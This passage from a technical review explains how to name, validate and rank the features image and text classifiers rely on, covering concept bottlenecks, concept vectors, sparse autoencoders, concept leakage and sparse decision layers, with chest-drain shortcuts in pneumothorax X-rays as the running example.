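A feature scores high when it is active on the inputs that the imitation gets wrong and its activation follows the errors. To save time, the method scores only candidates that are active in parts of the input that the teacher uses and the imitation ignores. The best candidate joins the set, and the process repeats until the accuracy gap closes or progress stops. On a dataset of ten easy classes, round 11 added a feature for toothed chains, which improved recognition of chainsaws, and round 15 added one for small spheres, which improved recognition of golf balls.

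Across six image datasets, the method kept an average of 145 features and was 0.4 points less accurate than the teacher. Adding features at random led to 231 features and a loss of 2.1 points. Skin lesion images were the hardest case, where the model needed 135 features to reach 90% of its own full accuracy, compared with at most 27 on three of the easier datasets. On text, the method used about 94 features to classify news articles and came within 0.2 points of the teacher's accuracy.

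Stammer and colleagues name the features last, when few enough remain that an automated agent can practically edit images to test what each one responds to. They recommend that a person check the names the agent proposes. They list as a limitation that the imitation will reproduce any shortcut the teacher relies on. This is an advantage when checking an existing classifier for shortcuts, and it makes the method better suited to that task than a bottleneck trained only on the true labels. The imitation is imperfect, because the researchers choose the features by comparison with the teacher but train the final decision layer on the true labels. The method also cannot find a feature that the autoencoder's dictionary lacks.

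*Concepts from Representations* (2026) takes a similar approach but names the concepts earlier. It extracts concepts from the network's representation, has a multimodal model describe and score them, selects some, and then rewrites each image's representation as a sparse combination of the selected concepts. Both methods combine supervised bottlenecks with sparse autoencoders. Stammer and colleagues cite Rocchi-Henry and colleagues (2025), who argue that bottlenecks and autoencoders are both sets of directions in a representation and differ only in whether human labels or the sparsity constraint selects them.

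### Training the network to resist small changes

Adversarial training names nothing, but it makes a network's own features easier to recognise. Ordinary networks often use faint patterns that people cannot see, so a tiny, carefully chosen change to the pixels can alter the prediction. Adversarial training searches for such changes while the network learns, and trains the network to get the altered images right:

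minimise, over the network's weights, the average of max L(x + δ, y), where the size of δ is at most ε

For each training image x with label y, the inner step searches for the change δ, of size at most ε, that increases the error L the most. The outer step then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image. A network trained this way gains little from patterns that a change of size ε can erase, so it has to rely on larger and more visible ones.

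Researchers can visualise a feature by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels to increase that feature. In an ordinary network the result usually looks like texture or static, but Engstrom and colleagues (2019) found that in adversarially trained networks it often resembles a recognisable part or object, which a person can try to name. This method needs no concept labels, so a feature may turn out to represent a background that nobody had listed.

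Adversarial training lowers accuracy more than most of the other methods do. When Madry and colleagues (2018) trained a large network this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, its accuracy on unaltered images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after standard training. Training also takes several times as long, because each step includes the search for δ. The network can still rely on a visible but wrong feature, such as the water behind a bird, which no tiny change to the pixels removes. Moayeri and colleagues (2022) found that some forms of adversarial training made networks rely more on spurious features such as backgrounds.

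### Which route fits which situation

The choice of method depends mainly on whether the classifier already exists. Concept activation vectors and sparse autoencoders examine an existing classifier as it is, while the other methods build a new one or replace its decision layer. If the team already suspects a cue, testing it with a concept activation vector takes the least work, since it needs only a few dozen example images. If the team has no particular cue in mind, a sparse autoencoder can find one, and the images that activate the suspicious feature can then be used to build a concept activation vector. When no classifier exists yet and experts agree on the concepts that define the label, as with arthritis grades, a concept bottleneck model gives the most reliable names, because annotators supplied them during training.

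| Route | Can it use an existing classifier? | Does it need concept labels? | Can it find a cue nobody listed? | Reported accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | No, developers train a new one | Yes, for the training examples | No | None on knee X-rays, 2.4 to 6.8 points on birds (Koh and colleagues) |
| Concept activation vectors and TCAV | Yes, unchanged | About 50 pairs of images per concept, or generated images | No | None |
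| Post-hoc bottleneck | Yes, with a new decision layer | As above, or only words if the network is CLIP | No | 0.016 of AUC on skin lesions to 18 points on CIFAR-100, less with a residual (Yuksekgonul and colleagues) |
| Label-free bottleneck | Yes, with a new decision layer | No | Only if the language model lists it | 2.4 to 5.0 points (Oikarinen and colleagues) |
| Prototypes | No, developers train a new one | No | Yes | At most about 3.5 points on birds |
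| Sparse autoencoder | Yes, unchanged | No | Yes | None for inspection; 7% to 10% of AUC if its features replace the representation (Wesp and colleagues) |
| Features selected to imitate a teacher | Yes, as the teacher | No | Yes | 0.4 points on average (Stammer and colleagues) |
| Adversarial training | No, developers retrain it | No | Yes | About 8 points on CIFAR-10 |

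## Testing whether a feature means what its name says

A reviewer who checks a classifier through named features needs the names to be right, and the evidence for a name depends on how the feature was obtained. The evidence is annotators' labels for a concept bottleneck model, example images for a concept activation vector, and usually a description of the few images that activate the feature most for a sparse autoencoder.

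Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as the set of inputs that show it and a feature as the set of inputs that activate it. A feature's error is the share of inputs that belong to one set but not the other, so a lower error means a better fit. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a chest drain, a tube that lets air escape from around a collapsed lung. A feature named "chest drain" is active on 80 of those and on 30 others. It misses 20 images and wrongly includes 30, so its error is 5%. A feature that was never active would have an error of only 10%, so for rare concepts the F1 score is more informative. F1 is twice the number of correct activations divided by the combined size of the two sets. It is 160/210 = 0.76 for the chest drain feature and 0 for the inactive one.

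Even a high F1 score can be misleading. Suppose that 100 of the patients have a collapsed lung and 90 of those have a drain. A feature that responded perfectly to collapsed lungs and ignored drains would get an F1 score of 0.90 for "chest drain", higher than the feature that does respond to drains. Only 20 of the 1,000 images could reveal the mistake: the 10 with a drain but no collapsed lung, and the 10 with a collapsed lung but no drain.

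### Concept leakage

Comparing sets also ignores how strongly a feature is active, and that strength can carry information. Suppose 100 X-rays show no chest drain and half of the patients have a collapsed lung. A concept predictor gives "chest drain" a score of 0.1 for every healthy patient and 0.3 for every patient with a collapsed lung. All the scores are below 0.5, so the predictor is 100% accurate on the concept. But if the decision layer multiplies the score by 10 and subtracts 2, it gets −1 for the healthy patients and +1 for those with a collapsed lung, and it classifies all of them correctly. Someone reading the weight would conclude that the classifier relies on drains, although there are no drains in the images. The difference between 0.1 and 0.3 could come from the lung itself or from a hospital tag.

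This is concept leakage: a concept's score carries information that its name does not cover. Researchers define it with mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the number of bits that knowing A reveals about B. If C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is its score and Y is the label, the score leaks information about the label when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

In the example, the left side is 1 bit and the right side is 0. A score can also leak information about another concept, when it reveals more about that concept than the true values of its own concept do. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) introduced a separate measure for each kind of leakage.

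*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) traces the early evidence to two papers from 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues made heat maps for the concept predictors of bottleneck models and found that a predictor could be accurate even when it relied on parts of the image that don't show the concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that when concept scores are continuous, the label predictor can use them to get information about other concepts or about the label.

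Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the cause is the training objective, which rewards each score for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for containing other information. In principle, a score could encode the whole image and still meet the objective.

To measure the leak, they left some attributes of the images off the concept list. They trained one classifier to predict a missing attribute from the true concepts alone, and another to predict it from the true concepts plus the bottleneck's scores. Leakage is the reduction in uncertainty from adding the scores, as a share of the total uncertainty about the attribute. They also trained a modified bottleneck with a penalty that pulls each score towards one fixed value when the concept is present and another when it is absent. This discourages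 differences like the one between 0.1 and 0.3, because both images lack the concept and should have the same score.

| Dataset and label | Leakage, ordinary bottleneck | Leakage, strictest penalty | Label accuracy, ordinary bottleneck | Label accuracy, strictest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (shape of an object on a robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (shape of an object in a simple room) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
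| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds (200 species) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animal classes) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The first two rows show that the ordinary bottleneck identified an object's shape almost perfectly, although the listed concepts contain little information about shape. Nearly all of its success therefore came from leaked information, and an explanation of its predictions in terms of the named concepts would have been almost entirely false. On Shapes3D, the scores also removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the room's orientation, which is irrelevant to the task of identifying the object's shape.

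Leakage was much smaller on the birds, probably because the twelve listed attribute groups nearly determine the species, which in turn determines most of the missing attributes. Low leakage on the birds is therefore weak evidence that a bottleneck won't leak on X-rays. The penalty also worked poorly on CIFAR-10, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing leakage completely is hard when images vary a lot.

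### The dispute over whether leakage matters

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage occurs but disputes that it always does harm. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a classifier without leakage will be inaccurate, and people are unlikely to use it. The paper therefore defines a form of "benign" leakage that meets two conditions:

- The representation keeps all the information about the label that the listed concepts leave out.
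- The information about each listed concept stays in one identifiable part of the representation, so that a person who corrects the concept changes that part and leaves the rest alone.

To test the idea, Espinosa Zarlenga trained bird classifiers with only 22 listed concepts. An independent bottleneck, which has little leakage, reached 47.6% accuracy. The other model used 500 unnamed values alongside the 22 concept scores, and its training also penalised label errors made when the true concept values replaced the scores. It reached 73.3% accuracy and predicted the concepts about equally well, with an AUC of 93.7% against 93.9% for the independent bottleneck.

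The two models also weighted the concepts similarly. On average, 4.31 of the five concepts with the largest weights for a species were the same in both models. Two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starting points shared 4.45. Without the extra training term, the overlap was only 2.01. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that people who call the independent bottleneck interpretable have no clear reason not to call the leaky one interpretable too.

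That conclusion is reasonable for someone who wants a partial explanation and an accurate classifier, but less reassuring for someone looking for a wrong association. The 500 unnamed values raised accuracy by almost 26 points, even though they had few of the largest weights. Many small weights together had a large effect, which looking only at the five largest would miss. The first condition for benign leakage also allows spurious correlations. If a hospital tag predicts the diagnosis in the training data, it carries information about the label that the concept list leaves out, so a representation must keep it to meet the condition. Espinosa Zarlenga calls worries about such shortcuts legitimate, but regards shortcuts as a problem of neural networks in general and does not try to address the concern.

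For checking a classifier, where the extra information is stored matters more than whether it exists. If it is in unnamed values, a reviewer can see that the explanation is partial and investigate the rest, but the reviewer gets no such warning if it is in the score for "chest drain". This leakage can also make corrections to the score behave unpredictably.

A team can test its own bottleneck for leakage if it has concept labels. Debole and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier of celebrity photographs that hides the name of a basketball team in the score for "young" because the team name helps to identify men. Their test sorts the concepts from the least to the most correlated with the label. For each number ℓ from 1 to k, it trains two linear classifiers to predict the label from the ℓ least correlated concepts. One uses the true values and the other uses the model's scores.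 If F(ℓ) is the F1 score with the true values and G(ℓ) is the F1 score with the model's scores, the leakage is

LEAK = [the average of max(G(ℓ) − F(ℓ), 0)] / [1 − the average of F(ℓ)]

Suppose there are two concepts. With only the less relevant one, the true values give an F1 score of 0.5 and the model's scores give 0.8. With both concepts, each classifier gets 0.9. The numerator is 0.15 and the denominator is 0.3, so LEAK is 0.5, halfway between no leakage and the maximum.

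A warning sign that is easier to check is that the concept scores predict one another better than the true concept values predict one another. Almudévar and colleagues compared this measure with their leakage figures across models and found rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.90 on the five datasets. The measure needs no labels beyond those for the listed concepts, so a team could use it without knowing which attributes the list omits.

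### Concept vectors that respond to the surroundings

Researchers usually judge a concept activation vector by how accurately its separator tells new images with the concept from images without it. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested whether this accuracy means anything by building vectors without a single example of the concept. They used a network trained on ImageNet and 148 kinds of object, and followed these steps for each:

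1. Fit an ordinary separator for the concept, such as "horse", using 50 photographs with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run this separator on more photographs without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing one.
3. Fit a second separator that treats those 50 photographs as the horse examples.
4. Test both separators on the same new photographs, half of which really contain a horse.

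The ordinary separators averaged 81% accuracy, and those trained without any real examples averaged 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The two vectors for a concept also pointed in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.62. By comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two objects from similar scenes, had a similarity of 0.44.

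The similarity arises partly because the first separator chose the photographs for the second. The 74% accuracy is stronger evidence. Some of the wrongly classified photographs may have contained look-alikes, such as cows, and a vector that responds to four-legged animals is at least related to horses. But images generated to activate the ordinary vectors showed cars with roads, boats with water, and horses with grass or hay.

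In a second experiment, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested the effect of the surroundings by replacing the backgrounds of the test photographs with random images that did not contain the concept. Accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1% for ordinary separators, and from 80.4% to 53.5% for vectors computed as the difference between two averages. The altered photographs look unnatural, which may explain part of the fall, but separators trained on outlines of the objects lost much less. Their accuracy was lower on normal photographs, at 63.3%, but the best on altered ones, at 59.0%.

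More examples helped the ordinary separators but not the difference of averages. If 99 out of 100 horse photographs show a field, the one exception barely moves the average, but a separator can adjust its boundary to classify that photograph correctly. The concept examples should therefore include as many unusual settings as possible.

The vectors were still related to their concepts. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues moved the representation towards "dog", the scores for dog breeds rose in about 70% of cases, compared with around 50% for most other classes. But a vector named "water" may combine water with sky, reeds and boats. A high TCAV score would then show that the classifier is sensitive to the mixture, and a reviewer would not know which part to object to.

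One possible repair is to subtract the direction learned from the wrongly classified images. If v is the ordinary vector, u is the vector from the false examples, and both have length 1, the corrected vector is

v − (u·v)·u

At the average similarity of 0.62, the subtraction removes about 38% of the vector's squared length. For "car", the corrected vector responded much less to vegetation and road. However, the false examples may also share genuine properties with the concept, which the subtraction would remove too.

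### Concept predictors that rely on the wrong part of the image

When a concept has a location in the image, such as a beak or a chest drain, another test is whether the evidence for its score comes from that location. Margeloiu and colleagues made heat maps for this purpose in 2021. Espinosa Zarlenga also cites 2025 work by Raman and colleagues, who found that concept scores may not depend on the region of the image where the concept appears.

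Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues quantified this test for concept vectors. Their representation keeps a grid of positions, and a linear separator's score is a sum over those positions, so each position's contribution can be calculated exactly. They measured the share of the positive contributions that fell inside the object's outline. The share was 16% for ordinary separators, 19% when the separator had to weight every position equally, and 23% when it was trained on outlines. How low these figures are depends on the size of the objects, since a vector that responded equally to every position would score the fraction of the image that the object covers.

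The maps also showed that the "building" vectors often relied on the upper corners of the photograph. The researchers suspect that the corners indicate whether a photograph was taken outdoors. The other ways of visualising the vectors did not easily show this reliance on the corners.

Localisation is useful evidence, but it has two limits. Each position in a late layer combines information from a wide area of the image, so a contribution that appears inside the outline may depend on something outside it. Like any heat map, the test also shows where the evidence is but not what the network computed from it.

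### Names that no image can show

When a language model writes the list of concepts, some may describe things that cannot appear in a picture. Asked how to recognise a crow, it might reasonably mention a harsh call. Debole and colleagues note that popular bottlenecks built this way contain irrelevant or non-visual concepts that still affect the predictions, and that filtering can miss some invalid ones.

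CLIP still scores a concept that makes no sense for a photograph, such as "harsh call", and the score will probably be high for images of birds that captions associate with noise. The label-free method's check on similarity to CLIP does not catch this fault, because the network's scores for the phrase can match CLIP's perfectly. The resulting feature may stand for the crow itself, or for the perches and skies that usually surround it, and a reviewer cannot tell which from its name.

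This fault is easy to find. Before training, a person can check whether two people looking at the same photograph could agree on whether each concept on the list applies. Concepts that fail should be removed, even if accuracy drops, because a drop would mean that the feature had been supplying information other than what its name describes.

### Faults of sparse autoencoders

The features of a sparse autoencoder start without names, so people tend to examine them more critically than they examine concept vectors. These features have four faults of their own, which researchers have studied mostly in language models, where autoencoders are most common.

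#### One feature for several unrelated things

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active on both tigers and cars. If it responds more strongly to tigers, then the 20 images that activate it most will all show tigers, and the feature will be named after tigers. Looking at images from the whole range of activations, including the weak ones, would reveal the cars.

Part of this problem is geometric. In the simplest kind of autoencoder, a feature is active when a weighted sum passes a threshold, so the inputs that activate it all lie on one side of a flat boundary. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single feature can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates every example of the concept from everything else. If no such boundary exists, more training will not produce the feature. The inputs that activate several chosen features at once may still match the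 concept, so a reviewer may have to name a combination of features.

#### A feature that misses cases its name covers

This fault is called absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for medical devices and another for chest drains. An X-ray with a drain should activate both, but the sparsity rule penalizes using two features where one would do. The autoencoder can use just one by building the "medical device" direction into the "chest drain" feature. The "medical device" feature then activates for pacemakers but not for drains. A reviewer who saw that the "medical device" feature was inactive on X-rays of collapsed lungs would wrongly conclude that devices played no part in the diagnosis. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that training on more data did not reliably reduce absorption.

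#### Features that change between training runs

Ghosh and colleagues describe earlier work by Paulo and Belrose, who trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points and got substantially different features. Gerasimov and colleagues later qualified this finding. They found that the unstable features contributed little to reconstruction or prediction, and that these features fell into groups that together covered the same part of the representation in every run, although the autoencoder divided that part into features differently from run to run.

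Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens (pieces of text) with one trained on 500 million, matching the features one to one. A feature counted as recovered if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity above 0.7. For one type of autoencoder on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the share of recovered features was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For another type, it rose from 28% to 47%. Reconstruction was already close to that of the largest run. Even matched features could have unrelated descriptions. One responded to medical words in the small run, while its closest partner in the large run responded to mathematical expressions and code.

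#### Correlated features merged into one

Merging, where one feature represents two concepts, is the most serious fault when looking for wrong associations, because the cue and the label are correlated in the training data by definition. Suppose that an image's representation is a sum of up to two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for a waterbird and one for water. Of 100 images, 90 contain both, 5 contain only the bird and 5 contain only the water. The autoencoder has two features and may use only one per image. If its features are the two true directions, it has a squared error of 1 on each of the 90 images that contain both, or 90 in total. If its features are "bird plus water" and "bird alone", it rebuilds 95 images perfectly and has an error of 0.5 on each of the 5 images with only water, or 2.5 in total.

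Training will therefore favour the merged feature. The images that activate it most all contain waterbirds, so a person would probably name it "waterbird" and approve it. The dictionary would have no separate feature for water that might make them suspicious.

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) showed that an autoencoder can mix correlated features together when it is allowed too few features per input. The simplest test used data made from five known features, with an average of two active per input. One feature was correlated with each of the other four. An autoencoder that could use two features per input learned all five correctly. When limited to an average of 1.8, it mixed the correlated feature into each of the other four, even though it had started from the correct solution. The other four, which were not correlated with one another, did not mix with each other.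 When the correlation was negative, the autoencoder mixed in a negative amount, so a feature would partly mean the absence of something else.

A larger test used data with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, but allowed the autoencoder only 5 active features. The trained autoencoder had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built by hand from the true features, so wrong features can reconstruct the data better than the right ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when the limit is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so small training steps will lead away from it. Allowing too many active features causes mixing too, but many features remain intact, whereas a limit that is too low damages nearly all of them.

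One proposed warning sign, which needs no labels, is the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of directions in the dictionary. It rises when many features share the same mixed-in parts. In the artificial data, it was lowest when the limit on active features was correct. In two language models, it climbed steeply when the limit fell below about 200, and the features were best at identifying known concepts near that point. Many published autoencoders use fewer than 100 active features. The measure sometimes stays flat over a wide range of limits, so it is better at ruling out a limit that is far too low than at finding the best one.

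None of these experiments involved an image classifier, so the amount of merging in such networks may differ, but the waterbird calculation does not depend on the kind of data. A team that suspects a cue can reduce the risk by training the autoencoder on images where the cue and the label are less correlated, since the correlation makes merging worthwhile.

### Four tests, in order

The test that takes the least work comes first, and a feature that fails it needs a new name or no name before anyone runs the other tests.

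1. Test the feature on labelled examples that played no part in naming it. Include images that activate it weakly as well as strongly, and some that don't activate it at all, since a missed case can only turn up among those. Report an F1 score or AUC, because accuracy is high for any rare concept. With 100 images of the concept, a detection rate of 90% is uncertain by about 6 points either way. This test exposes names that were simply wrong, features with several meanings, and absorption.

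2. Test it on cases where the concept and the label disagree. For "chest drain", this means drains without a collapsed lung and collapsed lungs without a drain. If the average activation is 0.9 when both are present, 0.2 for a drain alone, 0.8 for a collapsed lung alone and 0.1 for neither, the feature follows the lung, whatever its name. Then compare the scores of sick and healthy patients among images that all lack a drain. A consistent difference indicates leakage. These cases are rare in the training data, so the team may have to collect them from another hospital or create them by editing images. This is the most important test for wrong associations, because it is the only one of the four that separates the concept from the label directly.

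3. If the concept has a location, measure how much of the positive evidence comes from there, and compare that with the share of the image the concept occupies. Then replace the background and see whether the score holds. A feature can pass both checks and still respond to the wrong property of the right object, so this test cannot replace the one with conflicting cases.

4. Train the autoencoder or fit the concept vector again with a different random seed, and for a concept vector also with different examples. Check whether a feature with a similar direction appears and whether it passes the same tests. If it doesn't, check whether a small group of features from the new run covers the same images. A merged feature may well reappear in every run, since the correlation that produces it is in the data, so stability is no proof that the name is right.

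## Finding which features drive the predictions

A reviewer who trusts the names of the features can calculate what each one adds to a prediction. When the decision layer is linear, the calculation is exact. The contribution of feature i to the score for class c is the feature's weight for that class times its value on the input:

contribution = wᵢ(c) · hᵢ

The contributions and the constant b(c) add up to the score.

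### A chest drain and a collapsed lung

In an invented example, a classifier looks for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays using three named features. "Visible lung edge" is the thin line where the collapsed lung ends, which is medical evidence of the condition. "Chest drain" is a sign of treatment. "Portable scan" means staff brought the machine to the bedside, usually because the patient was too ill to move. One patient has a faint lung edge, a drain and a portable scan.

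| Term | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −1.5 |
| Visible lung edge | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Chest drain | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Portable scan | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Score | | | 2.1 |

With only two possible answers, the classifier needs just one score s, which 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts to a probability. A score of 2.1 gives a probability of 0.89. The drain contributes about four times as much to this score as the lung edge. If the same patient had no drain, the score would be −0.4 and the probability 0.40, so a classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 would report a healthy lung.

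A pneumothorax classifier that relies on chest drains misses the patients who most need a diagnosis. Doctors insert a drain after they find the pneumothorax, so patients who have one are already being treated and gain little from a correct prediction. Patients whose collapsed lung nobody has noticed have no drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) describes this pattern in real data. Most X-rays in the pneumothorax class showed drains, and performance on the cases without them was far worse than the overall result suggested, so a regulator who saw only the overall result could approve such a classifier.

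The same cue can produce other faults that look unrelated. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined why pneumothorax classifiers perform differently on men and women in two public X-ray collections, where the share of patients with drains also differs by sex. The performance gap was statistically significant with the natural mix of drains (p < 0.001), but not after the researchers balanced the data by drain (p > 0.1). This does not prove that the gap vanished, but the drain probably explains much of it.

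Few X-rays are labelled for drains, so the drain feature is uncertain. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a separate drain detector to label one of the collections and discarded every X-ray the detector could not classify confidently. The detector reached an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images.

### From one patient to a whole class

A reviewer can find which features drive the predictions for a class by averaging each feature's contribution over many patients. Suppose that 75 of 100 pneumothorax patients have a drain and that the lung edge has an average value of 0.5. The drain then contributes 2.5 × 0.75 = 1.88 on average and the lung edge 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the drain ranks first. The average doesn't show that the drain contributes nothing for the other 25 patients, so a reviewer who finds a suspect feature should repeat the calculation for the inputs that lack it.

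The choice of zero also matters. If nearly every patient in a hospital has a portable scan, its 0.5 raises everyone's score and does not explain why this patient's score is high. Subtracting each feature's average value fixes this:

contribution relative to average = wᵢ(c) · (hᵢ − average of hᵢ)

Suppose the averages over all patients are 0.2 for the lung edge, 0.3 for the drain and 0.8 for the portable scan. The relative contributions are then 0.3, 1.75 and 0.1, and the constant becomes −0.05. The total is still 2.1, but the portable scan now contributes only 0.1 of it.

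### Why a dense layer defeats this reading

A real decision layer is much larger than this example. ResNet-50, a common image network, computes 2,048 features for each image, so its decision layer for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet has more than two million weights. The layer is dense, meaning that almost none of these weights are zero.

Naming and checking 2,048 features for every class is impractical, but checking only the largest contributions can be misleading. Suppose that 50 features respond to chest drains, each with a weight of 0.05 and a value of 1. Together they add 2.5 to the score, as much as the single drain feature did. Each adds less than a tenth of what the lung edge adds, so none of them would appear in a list of the ten largest contributions.

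Even when every feature has a name, it can be hard to tell which ones drive a prediction. *CI-CBM* (2026) describes a concept bottleneck model, whose features are all named. When its developers trained the decision layer without a penalty on the number of concepts, the model still classified their example image correctly. But each of the top-ranked concepts contributed only marginally, and the many remaining concepts together outweighed them.

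### Fitting a sparse layer with the elastic net

*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) proposes keeping a trained network's features unchanged and replacing only the decision layer with a sparse one. A reviewer then needs to examine only the features with non-zero weights.

They used the elastic net, an established method from statistics. For a model with one numerical output, it finds the weights β and the constant β₀ that minimise

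(1/2N) · ‖Xβ + β₀ − y‖² + λ · [(1 − α) · ½‖β‖₂² + α · ‖β‖₁]

Here N is the number of training examples, y holds the correct answers, and X holds the feature values, rescaled so that each feature has mean 0 and variance 1. Rescaling makes the weights comparable, since otherwise a feature with large values would need only a small weight to have the same effect. The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second is a penalty that combines the sum of the squared weights, ‖β‖₂², with the sum of their absolute values, ‖β‖₁. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α divides it between the two sums. For classification, the usual classification loss replaces the squared error.

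The absolute values are what produce exact zeros. After each ordinary training step, the solver shrinks every weight by the following rule, where a comes from the absolute-value penalty and q from the squared penalty:

- If β is greater than a, it becomes (β − a)/(1 + q).
- If β is less than −a, it becomes (β + a)/(1 + q).
- Otherwise it becomes 0.

With a = 0.1 and q = 0.01, a weight of 2.5 shrinks to 2.38, while a weight of 0.05 becomes 0. A feature stays in the model only if it reduces the error enough to offset this shrinkage at every step.

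When several features nearly duplicate each other, a penalty on absolute values alone may keep any one of them and drop the others. Adding a squared penalty makes strongly correlated features enter the model together. A single cue can therefore still be split across several features in a sparse model, so a reviewer who finds three drain features on the list should add up their contributions before ranking them.

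Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so the solver tries a whole series. It starts at the smallest value for which every weight is zero:

λ_max = the largest value, over all features j, of |x₁ⱼy₁ + … + x_Nⱼy_N| / (Nα)

It then lowers λ in 100 steps to a thousandth of that value, starting each fit from the previous solution. This produces the regularisation path, a series of classifiers that runs from one that uses no features to one that uses many. The order in which features enter the path gives a second ranking of their importance. Wong and colleagues observed that features that entered early tended to match the class better.

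They set aside a tenth of the training data and chose the sparsest classifier on the path whose accuracy on that data was within 5% of the best. Their new solver made fitting the path practical for large networks. It took 33 minutes for 50,000 images, compared with 776 minutes for the standard software, and about 6 hours for all of ImageNet.

The sparse layer, like the post-hoc bottlenecks of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, is a new classifier built on existing features, so a fault found in it may not exist in the original classifier and needs to be checked there.

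### What a sparse layer costs and what it gains

Wong and colleagues compared dense and sparse layers on image classifiers and on text classifiers built from the language model BERT. They measured accuracy with all the features, with only the highest-weighted features (ten for images, five for text), and with all except those features.

| Task | Dense: all | Dense: top features only | Dense: without top features | Sparse: all | Sparse: top features only | Sparse: without top features |
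|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 61.23% | 28.99% | 34.65% | 59.99% | 45.82% | 19.83% |
| Ten kinds of place | 83.30% | 83.60% | 81.20% | 77.40% | 77.40% | 10.00% |
| Film review sentiment | 91.51% | 53.10% | 91.28% | 90.37% | 90.37% | 50.92% |
| Toxic comments | 83.33% | 55.35% | 57.87% | 82.47% | 82.33% | 50.00% |

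On ImageNet, the sparse layer used 20 to 30 features per class and lost 1.8 percentage points of accuracy. Keeping only the top ten features lowered the sparse layer's accuracy by no more than 2.5 points and the dense layer's by 15.6 points.

The results without the top features matter as much to someone who wants to remove a cue. After losing its ten largest features for each class, the dense ImageNet layer was still 55.22% accurate, while the sparse layer kept little of its accuracy. Someone who deleted a cue from the dense layer's top ten could not be sure it was gone, because the remaining features might also carry it.

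A dense layer's top features can represent the whole layer poorly. In sentiment classification, the five largest features alone were barely more accurate than chance, while the rest of the layer reached 91.28% accuracy, so a reviewer who read only those five would have learned almost nothing about the classifier.

The gains varied by task. In classifying ten kinds of place, sparsity lowered accuracy by 5.9 points, and the dense layer's top ten features had already matched its full accuracy. For comments labelled "severe toxic", the sparse layer was 67.57% accurate overall but no better than guessing when limited to its top five features. It is worth measuring how much of each new classifier's accuracy the short list reproduces, since the calculation is quick.

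### Whether people can predict the model from its features

A short list of features may still mean nothing to a reader. To test whether people could understand the features, Wong and colleagues asked online workers to predict the model's behaviour from them alone. Each task covered one of 100 ImageNet classes and showed five features that the layer used for that class, along with their weights. Each feature was shown as a synthetic image that strongly activated it. Without being told the name of the class, the workers chose which of three photographs best matched the features. The correct answer was the photograph to which the model gave the highest probability for that class.

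| Photograph with the highest probability | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 35.6% correct | 63.0% correct |
| It belonged to the class | 44.0% | 72.2% |
| It belonged to another class | 30.6% | 57.3% |

Random guessing gives 33.3%. The last row is the most informative, because workers who simply guessed the class and looked for it would have done badly there. With the sparse layer, workers could often predict even the model's mistakes.

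The study covered 2,000 tasks, each done by up to five workers, and used the adversarially trained network, whose sparse layer had about 39 features per class. The result may be weaker for an ordinary network, whose features are harder to recognise in synthetic pictures. The task measures whether people can predict what a model will do, which is easier to test than whether they notice that it relies on the wrong associations.

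### Biases that the short lists revealed

The clearest discovery came from two BERT models that flag toxic comments. Earlier researchers had found that the first, Toxic-BERT, treated mentions of religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. The second, Debiased-BERT, was trained in an attempt to remove that bias.

Wong and colleagues used LIME to estimate how much each word in a sentence raised or lowered a text feature's value. LIME alters an input many times and fits a simple linear model to the results. The researchers averaged the estimates for each word over the whole validation set and described the feature by the 30 strongest words.

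In the sparse version of Toxic-BERT, identity words made up 27% of the words describing the features that counted towards toxicity. In the dense version, they made up only 7.5% of the words for the ten largest features. Both versions had the bias, but someone reading the dense layer could easily have missed it. The researchers who first measured the bias had to collect labels showing which groups the comments mentioned.

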